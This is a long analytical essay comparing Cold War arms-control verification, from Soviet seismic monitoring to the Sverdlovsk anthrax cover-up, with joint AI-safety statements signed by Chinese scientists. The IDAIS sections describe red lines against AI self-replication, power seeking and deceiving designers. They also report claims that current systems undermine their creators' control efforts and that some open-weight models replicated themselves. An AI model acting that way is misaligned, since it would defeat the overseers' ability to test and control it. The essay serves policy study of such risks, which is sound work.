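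American opponents of a test ban also worried that the Soviet Union would set off its bombs in huge caverns, which would muffle them by a factor of 300 and make a 30-kiloton test look roughly like a 100-ton one. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, call this figure exaggerated, but even a smaller factor makes detecting weak signals important. So the American team chose seismometers that recorded high frequencies, and the permanent instruments went into boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The seismologists also set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the rock under the site carried waves. Foreign governments could use such measurements to estimate the size of Soviet tests even after the Americans had gone home.

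Velikhov liked to tell a story, reported by von Hippel, that Gorbachev suggested dropping the project after Politburo hardliners objected to foreign monitors, and that he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The surviving decision, translated in National Security Archive's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), complicates this. It is dated 9 July, the day the team arrived, and accepts a memorandum of 25 June from several officials, including Yefim Slavsky, the minister who had outmanoeuvred Sakharov over the duplicate test in 1962. So the leadership had approved the stations by the day the Americans began work, though Velikhov had certainly run ahead of the hardliners.

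The military obtained an important condition in the agreement, that the monitors would be switched off if Soviet testing resumed (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). In February 1987, after an American test, Gorbachev decided to resume testing. The NRDC's team switched off its equipment, and a member of the group said the Soviets had told them to keep it off for at least three days, according to the news report *Soviets to resume N-testing*. The monitors therefore could not record the Soviet nuclear explosion.

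The stations were still useful while the moratorium lasted. The first recordings showed earthquakes and no tests, and an explosion nearby would have been hard to miss. The condition that the visitors switch off during tests also helped them, because the Soviet Union could not ask them to do so without revealing that a test was coming. It could still have tested secretly at another site, although Norwegian seismometers covered the one in the Arctic. Only one of the three stations had American staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*, so the NRDC had to trust its Soviet colleagues at the other two.

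Outsiders did not have to trust Moscow's motives, because a seismometer records the same ground motion whatever its host hopes to gain. The Central Committee had told its propaganda department to exploit the experiment. One of the American seismologists strongly suspected that the Soviets had reasons other than science, but he told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that this did not prevent valuable experiments.

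Some officials in Washington did not want the evidence. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, who worked in the Pentagon office that opposed a test ban, explained that his colleagues had made verification their main public objection because it was a "showstopper", and the NRDC was trying to remove that objection.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American spy satellite found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The rule was meant to keep either side from building inland radars that could guide interceptors against incoming warheads, a task called battle management. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of miles inland and faced across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

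Soviet officials privately knew that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Central Committee, wrote in an internal note, since published in translation by the National Security Archive, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. Hoffman writes that the CIA had worked out the radar's real purpose by that June, but its report remained secret until 2000. The radar was meant to close a gap in the early-warning system, and the builders had put it at a site the treaty did not allow to save money and be near transport. According to Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet arms-control experts, a legal site in the far north would have meant building in harsh weather with no infrastructure, and the defence minister and General Staff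 settled the argument in favour of Krasnoyarsk.

In September 1987 Velikhov got permission to take three American congressmen, their staff, Cochran and some journalists to the Krasnoyarsk radar. They spent about four hours at the site and took about 1,000 photographs. On their return they said that the radar did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They had found shoddy construction, no protection against a nearby nuclear blast, and at least two years of work still to do. The State Department replied that the findings had not changed its view.

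Two years later, on 23 October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave the Soviet parliament a different answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports the speech. A month earlier he had told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the radar was for early warning.

| | Visitors, September 1987 | Shevardnadze, autumn 1989 |
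|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Unlikely ever to serve missile defence; the hosts said it tracked satellites | Early warning of missile attack |
| Location | Inland, but not treated as a present breach | "Built at the wrong place" |
| The treaty | No violation "at this time" | "Directly and openly violated" |
| What should happen | Moscow might trade it for American concessions | Complete dismantling |

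The visitors were right about the hardware. This kind of radar steers its beam electronically, and its elements normally have to be about half a wavelength apart, so anyone can estimate the wavelength by measuring the spacing. The width of the beam is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a long wavelength gives only an approximate position, good enough to warn of an attack but not to steer an interceptor. Von Hippel and colleagues say the spacing showed that the radar was for early warning and could not manage a battle.

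But the treaty prohibited early-warning radars at inland sites. The evidence that disproved the Pentagon's worst suspicion also disproved the Soviet cover story, and so strengthened the case that the radar was illegal. Anyone could determine the radar's location and direction from a satellite picture. The delegation misinterpreted the evidence, perhaps because its members thought an unfinished radar did not yet breach the treaty, or because they were relieved to find it harmless.

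Shevardnadze told parliament that the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this dubious, because in November 1987 Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum about what concessions to demand in return for the radar. The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* is a translation of it. The memorandum contains no admission of a breach, so it doesn't prove that he knew the legal position, but it does show that he knew why the Americans were complaining. As a last resort, the signatories were willing to dismantle the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that in July 1988 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov offered to dismantle the station but still insisted that it tracked "space objects".

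### Lasers and a warhead

In February 1987 Velikhov had also proposed opening Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan where, the Pentagon claimed, the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee's staff advised against it, writing that American visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. The leadership refused on 12 February.

When Velikhov took Americans there in July 1989, they found lasers about as powerful as those Western factories could buy. The operators said they had never managed to detect a reflection from a satellite. Von Hippel, who was in the group, called the place "sort of a relic". Moscow could have embarrassed the Pentagon by opening the site two years earlier, but it would have embarrassed itself too.

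Three days before that visit, on 5 July 1989, Velikhov and Cochran had carried out an experiment on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea. The two governments were negotiating a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet side wanted it to cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships. American negotiators replied that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from an ordinary one without an intrusive inspection. The Soviet navy let scientists test this claim on the *Slava* with a nuclear-armed missile in one of its launch tubes.

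The American physicists placed a germanium crystal, which measures the energy of individual gamma rays, on top of the tube. After measuring for about 20 minutes through 8 centimetres of steel, they had clear peaks at the energies of gamma rays from uranium-235 and plutonium-239. They also found traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, and concluded that the Soviet Union had reused reactor uranium in its weapons. A Soviet team flew past in a helicopter carrying a neutron detector. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons as its atoms split spontaneously, and the detector picked up the warhead at up to 70 metres, where it counted about one neutron a second. If the effects of the air and the sea surface are ignored, the signal falls with the square of the distance, so it would be about five times stronger at 30 metres.

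The test showed that detectors could find an unshielded warhead in a known place on deck. It did not show how many warheads other Soviet ships carried, or whether the method would work on a warhead deep in a hull. The United States did not accept binding verification, and the two sides settled for a ceiling of 880 such missiles each and a yearly exchange of figures.

Yuli Khariton, still scientific director of the Installation, had protested against the gamma-ray measurement, but Gorbachev overruled him. Khariton told von Hippel in 1991 that he had feared American weapons designers could use it to reconstruct the warhead. He turned out to be right, as designers at the Livermore laboratory calculated the gamma rays from every design they could think of and found one that matched fairly well. Von Hippel doubted that this harmed the Soviet Union, but Khariton's objection shows why an ordinary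 government resists measurement even when it is not cheating.

### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. A military biological laboratory stood just upwind of the neighbourhood where most of them fell ill. The Soviet Union had ratified the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and producing such weapons but provided for no inspections. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals.

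In April 1988 three Soviet medical officials came to the United States to present this account at the invitation of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. Their leader, Pyotr Burgasov, had been a deputy health minister at the time of the outbreak. In Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, they described 96 cases of anthrax, 79 of the intestines and 17 of the skin. They said all 64 people who died had intestinal anthrax. They traced the outbreak to contaminated bone meal in cattle feed and to meat sold privately. Meselson and others found this plausible because anthrax in livestock was common in the region and one of the speakers was a physician who had treated the patients.

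The account withstood scrutiny partly because much of it was true. The number of deaths was nearly right, and the slides showed real intestinal damage. Testing the account required material that the officials had not chosen.

Faina Abramova, a pathologist in Sverdlovsk, carried out autopsies during the 1979 anthrax outbreak. When the KGB took away the hospital records, she and her colleague Lev Grinberg kept tissue samples and notes. In 1993 they and an American pathologist published their findings on 42 victims. Of these, 39 had bleeding in the gut, which fits the autopsy slides that Soviet doctors showed in 1988 to support their claim that tainted meat caused the outbreak. But all 42 had severe bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, a sign of inhaled anthrax. The bacteria had reached the gut later, through the blood. In 1998 American scientists found DNA from several strains of anthrax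 in preserved tissue from some of the victims, which is hard to explain by a single batch of contaminated feed.

Meselson had been proposing a study in the city since at least 1986, but he could begin only in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. His team interviewed victims' families and worked out where each victim had been during the day in early April 1979. On Monday 2 April, most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Several had attended military reserve classes there that week, which helped the team date the exposure. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line on 2 April. The team published its map in 1994 and concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory.

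Meselson could compare a colleague's word with a measurement on the same question. In 1988 he was inclined to accept the doctors' account, but his own map later showed that it was false.

### How the programme stayed hidden

Sverdlovsk was only a small part of the programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, which draws on interviews with former Soviet officials, describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and an organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat, set up in the 1970s, officially existed to make medicines and vaccines. This cover worked well because vaccines and biological weapons require much of the same equipment. A fermenter can grow bacteria for either, and satellite images cannot show which. The KGB watched all the employees, most of whom saw only their own part of the work.

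Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Melman had expected that with so many people involved, one leak would expose a violation, but Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before a senior insider told the West. If each of 30,000 people had independently had a one in 30,000 chance of reporting it in that period, the chance of at least one report would have been about 63 per cent. Most employees had no proof or no safe way to offer it, so their real chance of reporting was probably about one in 30,000.

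The insider was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Leningrad institute in the programme. He defected to Britain in late October 1989, within days of Shevardnadze's speech on the radar. According to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), Pasechnik told the British how large and ambitious Biopreparat was and that it was developing genetically engineered pathogens. Britain quietly told the United States, and on 14 May 1990 the two countries' ambassadors in Moscow delivered a formal protest.

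Soviet officials had been expecting questions since Pasechnik left. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident, and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident and that any exchange would contradict years of denials. Karpov, who had defended the radar story in 1988, withdrew the wording within a day. Two Central Committee staff members, including Katayev, who had been so frank about the radar, wrote that Karpov had had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons.

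On 1 August 1990 Shevardnadze gave Baker the Soviet reply, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons" (the text is in the National Security Archive's *Biological weapons*). Nine months earlier he had admitted that the Soviet Union had broken another treaty. It would have been a serious mistake to trust him about biological weapons because of that admission.

Alibek left for the United States in 1992. In December 1991 he had visited American laboratories with a Soviet delegation and seen old weapons plants that were disused or converted. By his account, this convinced him that the American programme his superiors had described did not exist. He told his American debriefers about plants that could make anthrax by the ton, and about work on plague and smallpox. He also said the Sverdlovsk accident happened because a worker removed a clogged filter and the next shift started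 the machinery without replacing it. He did not witness the accident, and specialists have questioned some of his later claims about what the programme achieved. But his account of its size agreed with that of Pasechnik, who had worked in a different part of it.

### Did anyone in the programme object?

No scientist in the Soviet biological programme is known to have campaigned against it as Sakharov did against atmospheric tests. In the January 1990 dispute, officials argued over what to tell foreigners, not whether to stop the work. Igor Domaradsky, a leading geneticist in Biopreparat, described long quarrels with his director in his memoirs, but they were mainly about how to run the research. A scientist with access to the leadership had helped start the programme's expansion. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy, persuaded the leadership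 that molecular biology could produce new weapons.

In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek describes something like internal dissent. He wrote that, after Pasechnik's defection, he helped draft a decree for Gorbachev that would end Biopreparat's weapons work. Gorbachev signed it in May 1990, but Alibek's superior had added a paragraph telling Biopreparat to keep its plants ready for future production. Alibek is the only witness and had reason to present himself well. If he is right, the proposal reached Gorbachev and official policy changed, but no foreigner knew about either. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude in *The Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) that Gorbachev tried to end the programme, but that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded.

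The silence may also reflect a gap in the record, because many of the programme's archives remain closed.

### Measurement by permission

These cases support a distinction between taking a scientist's word and being able to measure. Velikhov and the medical officials of 1988 were all Soviet experts speaking to friendly American scientists with their government's approval, so an American listener had no good way of telling which of them to believe. But Velikhov's guests brought seismometers, cameras and a germanium crystal, while Burgasov's audience was shown slides.

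Velikhov's guests could measure only what the Soviet leadership let them measure. Gorbachev had the seismometers switched off and kept Sary Shagan closed until 1989, and the hosts on the *Slava* chose the launch tube and rehearsed for weeks. Access depended on one man's consent, as Evangelista's theory of centralised states would predict. If Soviet leaders opened only sites where they had little to lose, outsiders could learn nothing from successful visits about the sites that stayed closed.

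The objection is right that outsiders could infer little from a refusal. Suppose a secretive government refuses visits 90 per cent of the time when it has something to hide and, out of habit or embarrassment, 80 per cent of the time when it does not. A refusal then raises the odds of a violation by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. For example, anyone who took the closure of Sary Shagan to visitors in 1987 as a sign of a powerful laser would have been wrong.

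But once visitors were inside, the host could not fully control what their instruments would find. A government that agrees to a measurement therefore takes a risk that it does not take when it approves a statement. The photographs from Krasnoyarsk undermined the hosts' cover story, and the *Slava* experiment revealed more about the warhead than Khariton wanted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a measurement wrongly clears a guilty site 5 per cent of the time and correctly clears an innocent one 95 per cent of the time. A clean result then divides the odds of a violation by 19.

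Some measurements needed no permission. The Norwegian array recorded the half-kiloton test in 1979, and a satellite found the radar in 1983. Physicists at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow told von Hippel that they had flown their neutron detector over American warships, and showed him pictures of the sailors waving. Such outside measurements made it easier for Moscow to consent to visits, because there was little left to hide at Krasnoyarsk by the time Velikhov let outsiders in. Biological weapons gave off no comparable signal that instruments abroad could reliably detect. The closest thing to one was the outbreak at Sverdlovsk, which officials could explain away for more than a decade.

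In biology, outsiders first needed a leak. Soviet leaders agreed to the first British and American visits, in January 1991, only after Pasechnik had told the West what to ask about and months of negotiation had followed the protest. The visitors left more suspicious. At an institute in Koltsovo, Siberia, a laboratory worker told a British inspector that his colleagues were working with smallpox virus, and senior staff then denied it. Abramova and Grinberg had to wait even longer, until a new government made it safe to publish findings from their samples.

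Permission also did not prove that the work had ended. In 1992 Russia told the United Nations that offensive research had taken place in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, and had all stopped on the day President Yeltsin banned it by decree. According to The Spectator (1993), the British foreign secretary and the American secretary of state wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that August to say they were still very concerned.

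## What have Chinese AI scientists signed?

Chinese AI scientists have mostly reached foreigners through joint statements, which they draft and sign with Western colleagues, whereas Velikhov and his colleagues invited foreigners to bring instruments. The longest series of statements comes from the IDAIS meetings. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from companies that build AI, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research group FAR.AI.

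| Meeting | Main danger | Signatories from China |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse of AI, and AI that escapes human control | 4 of 19 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five abilities or kinds of conduct that no AI system should have | 13 of 24 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use | 11 of 31 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its makers | 15 of 32 |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | At least 2 |

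The counts include only people based in mainland China. The counts for the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements come from a copy of the signatory lists on the IDAIS website. Some of the titles in those lists may be more recent than the signatures. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, is listed as a Nobel laureate under the Beijing statement, which he signed seven months before he won the prize.

### Oxford and registration

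The scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI, Russell's research centre, published their statement in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wrote that people could easily get around developers' safety filters, that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. They concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese text is stronger because it uses 将 (*jiang*), which normally means "will", where the English has "may".

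They asked governments to require registration from anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, including copies and derivatives of open-source models. Registration was meant to reveal risks that governments could not yet see. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track accidents, and require independent audits of the most advanced developers.

Developers would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross certain red lines, and to shut down every copy of any system that did. The signatories had not yet defined the red lines. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

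Besides Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two other people from China signed. Zeng Yi was a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. Zhang Hongjiang was chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute.

### The Beijing red lines

The second meeting, in a Beijing hotel on 10 and 11 March 2024, filled the gap. The signatories opened by recalling that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. Then they proposed five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

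1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
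4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Most of these lines forbid an ability, though the ban on power seeking forbids conduct. A system that could carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own would be over the line even if nobody had ever used it for one, so regulators would have to test systems rather than wait for incidents. The ban on deception protects the tests, because a system that can deceive its testers may pass any of them. The signatories did not quantify words such as "substantially" and "serious". They called for methods to make the lines testable before there was a real risk of any system crossing them, and put the burden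 of proof on developers.

They extended the Oxford proposal on registration to training runs (the long computations that produce a model) above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They also proposed an international audit to decide whether each country's regulations met common standards. Countries that failed would lose access to global markets. As the signatories worded it, each country's own regulators, not the auditors, would inspect its laboratories.

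On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm". One of the company heads was Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, who is not among the signatories.

All four of the Chinese signatories from Oxford signed again, and nine others joined them. The nine included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan ran BAAI, and Yang Yaodong was an assistant professor at Peking University. Zhang Peng was chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI (now also called Z.ai), Li Hang was head of research at ByteDance, the company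 behind TikTok, and Tian Tian was chief executive of the AI security company RealAI. The ninth was the investor Tian Suning.

### Checking claims between states

The scientists met in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024 and turned to how one state could know what another was doing. Their statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), warned that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for everyone, and that nobody yet had the science to control advanced systems. It proposed three arrangements.

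One proposal was a set of emergency agreements between national safety authorities, covering model registration, incident reporting, and tripwires that would trigger an agreed response. An international body would bring the authorities together. Another proposal would require developers to present a "safety case" before releasing any model above a set level of capability. A safety case is a quantitative argument, meant to convince other scientists, that a system is safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries already use them. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records.

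The remaining proposal was for research into verification, so that states could check developers' safety claims and, later, other states' claims, including their declarations of large training runs. The signatories listed three possible methods to research: independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wrote that such methods "may" one day allow states to check one another.

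The Venice signatories also suggested that states could give AI engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. Rotblat had wanted a disarmament treaty to create a duty to report violations. The signatories' suggestion was more limited, since they did not say whom an engineer should tell or what protection the engineer would have.

IDAIS lists eleven Chinese signatories to the statement. Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Wang and Yang Yaodong had previously signed in Beijing. The four new signatories were He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Tsinghua; Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua. FAR.AI's page also lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory, which would make twelve.

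The fourth meeting, co-hosted by the Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about deception. The signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. They asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release. They also called for red lines that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards, and for systems designed to be safe from the start. As in Beijing, they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

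Fifteen people from China signed in Shanghai, more than at any other meeting with a known list. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu, Xue, Tian Tian, He and Lu had signed before. The new names were:

- Wei Kai and Hu Naying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry;
- Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun;
- Xu Wei, a vice dean at Tsinghua;
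- Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong, of Fudan University;
- Fu Jie, of the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended, but his name is not on the list.

### London and attacks by non-state actors

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced a different kind of statement. Tsinghua Institute for AI Industry Research published the full text in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), or "Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin: Preventing large-scale harm to society from AI-driven attacks".

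The signatories predicted that within a year, non-state actors with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that previously only states had. They meant attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies or power grids, and thought some damage was already likely. They expected the same thing to happen more slowly in biology, where AI systems had begun to outperform experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

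Their requests were more specific than before. On cyberattacks, they asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write those thresholds into a legal compact. They also asked developers to give trusted defenders early access, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. On biology, they asked developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to remove the most dangerous biological material from the training data. They also asked governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

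Three of the five Beijing red lines concerned what an AI system might do against the people in charge of it, by copying itself, seeking power or deceiving them. The London signatories wrote almost entirely about how people might use AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The London text mentions loss of control once, in the closing paragraph, as one of the wider risks to come. It does not mention red lines, and it does not propose registering models or letting states check one another's claims. Instead, it proposes that each leading country build its own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities and share information about attacks.

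The two versions again differ in places. The English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese footnote defines them as people or groups acting without a government's authorisation. At the end, the English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, probably because of a translation error.

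Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names two Chinese signatories, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Based on these records, Yao is the only Chinese scientist who certainly signed all five statements.

### Other joint statements

Some Chinese scientists signed warnings about AI before IDAIS began. Zeng signed both of the best-known open letters of 2023, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers did. In May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks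 such as pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin also signed the May statement.

In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 others, including Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They argued that safety research was lagging far behind AI's capabilities, and repeated the request that a third of research budgets go to safety. They also wanted regulators to require whistleblower protection, incident reports and registration of the most advanced systems. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements contain no request for whistleblower protection.

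In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They did not endorse particular red lines. In explanatory notes, the organisers give a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring as an example, but they say the notes may not reflect every signatory's views.

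Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue signed the call. *Individual Signatories*, the campaign's longer list, adds Tang, Huang, Brian Tse, and two more people from Tsinghua, Liang Zheng and Zhan Xianyuan. Z.ai, BAAI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where Zeng is dean, signed as organisations. No other company that trains leading models, in any country, is on the list of organisations. The AI Whistleblower Initiative is also on that list.

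A month later the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical text. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes its call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Press reports at the time named Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories.

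Some warnings since then have been spoken. On 30 April 2026 Xue took part in a public meeting on Capitol Hill convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). He described existing agreements on AI as fragmented. MIRI quotes Zeng, speaking on a panel with Sanders, as saying that there was no scientific evidence or practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. In July 2026 the names of Xiao Yajun of Huawei, Pan of Fudan and Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University appeared in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which grew out of a scientific meeting in Singapore that May. It aims to increase investment in safety research, so being named in it does not necessarily mean having signed a warning.

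### Who signed and who did not

At least 25 people from China have signed one or more IDAIS statements. The table sorts them by the post that seems most important for judging their position.

| Group | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| University scientists and scholars | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xu Wei, He Tianxing (Tsinghua); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong (Fudan) | 7 |
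| Holders of state or advisory posts, present or past | Fu Ying (former vice minister); Xue Lan (State Council adviser); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences; former United Nations advisory body); Wei Kai, Hu Naying (CAICT) | 5 |
| Staff of state-backed laboratories | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao, Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 6 |
| Staff of companies that train leading models | Zhang Peng, Tang Jie (Zhipu); Li Hang (ByteDance); Zhu Yibo (StepFun) | 4 |
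| Others | Tian Tian (RealAI); Tian Suning (investor); Brian Tse (Concordia AI) | 3 |

The groups overlap. Tang is also a professor, Xue is also a university dean, and Yao, listed in the table as a university scientist, is a leading figure with Fu and Xue in CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Moving one or two people between rows would still leave most of the signatories in universities or bodies close to the state.

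The four company signatories are all founders or heads of research. No ordinary engineer from a company that trains leading Chinese models is on the lists for the first four meetings. Nobody signed from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot AI, which are among the best-known Chinese developers, and no signatory lists a post in the armed forces or the security services. Similarly, the only employee of a leading American developer who signed was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, in Venice and Shanghai.

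The initial signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include dozens of people from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, many with job titles such as research engineer or member of technical staff. Only one initial signatory, Tang, is from a Chinese company that trains leading models, and he founded that company.

### What the texts reveal about Chinese AI

The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not criticise any Chinese company, laboratory or ministry by name, and they reveal no unpublished facts about Chinese systems. The IDAIS summary of the Shanghai statement mentions no such criticism or disclosure. Of the four, only the London statement names China as a state, saying that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

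The statements criticize AI developers in general. In London, the signatories called the safeguards on existing AI systems "far from adequate" and said those on open-weight models were especially fragile. The point about open-weight models applies to the many Chinese developers that release them, including Zhipu, but also to American companies that do.

A signatory has named a Chinese system in a research paper. In December 2024, Pan and three colleagues at Fudan reported that two open-weight models, one from the American company Meta and one from Alibaba, could make working copies of themselves without human help. Alibaba's model succeeded in nine out of ten trials. The researchers concluded that both models had crossed the red line on self-replication. The paper revealed no secrets, since anyone could download the models and repeat the test.

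## Do the Chinese signatures express dissent, and do they affect policy?

Andrew Yao had already signed the Oxford and Beijing statements when Xi Jinping sent him a public letter in June 2024 praising his scientific work, so he had not lost the leadership's favour by signing. In July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

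His signatures could be dissent, advice from someone the state already trusts, or a service to the state's diplomacy. They could be all three at once, because a scientist may sign for one reason and the government may allow it for another.

### What the government says itself

Chinese leaders have made many similar warnings, and MIRI collected some of them in its July 2026 memo. In October 2023 the foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. The initiative also opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures", a complaint about American restrictions on selling chips to China.

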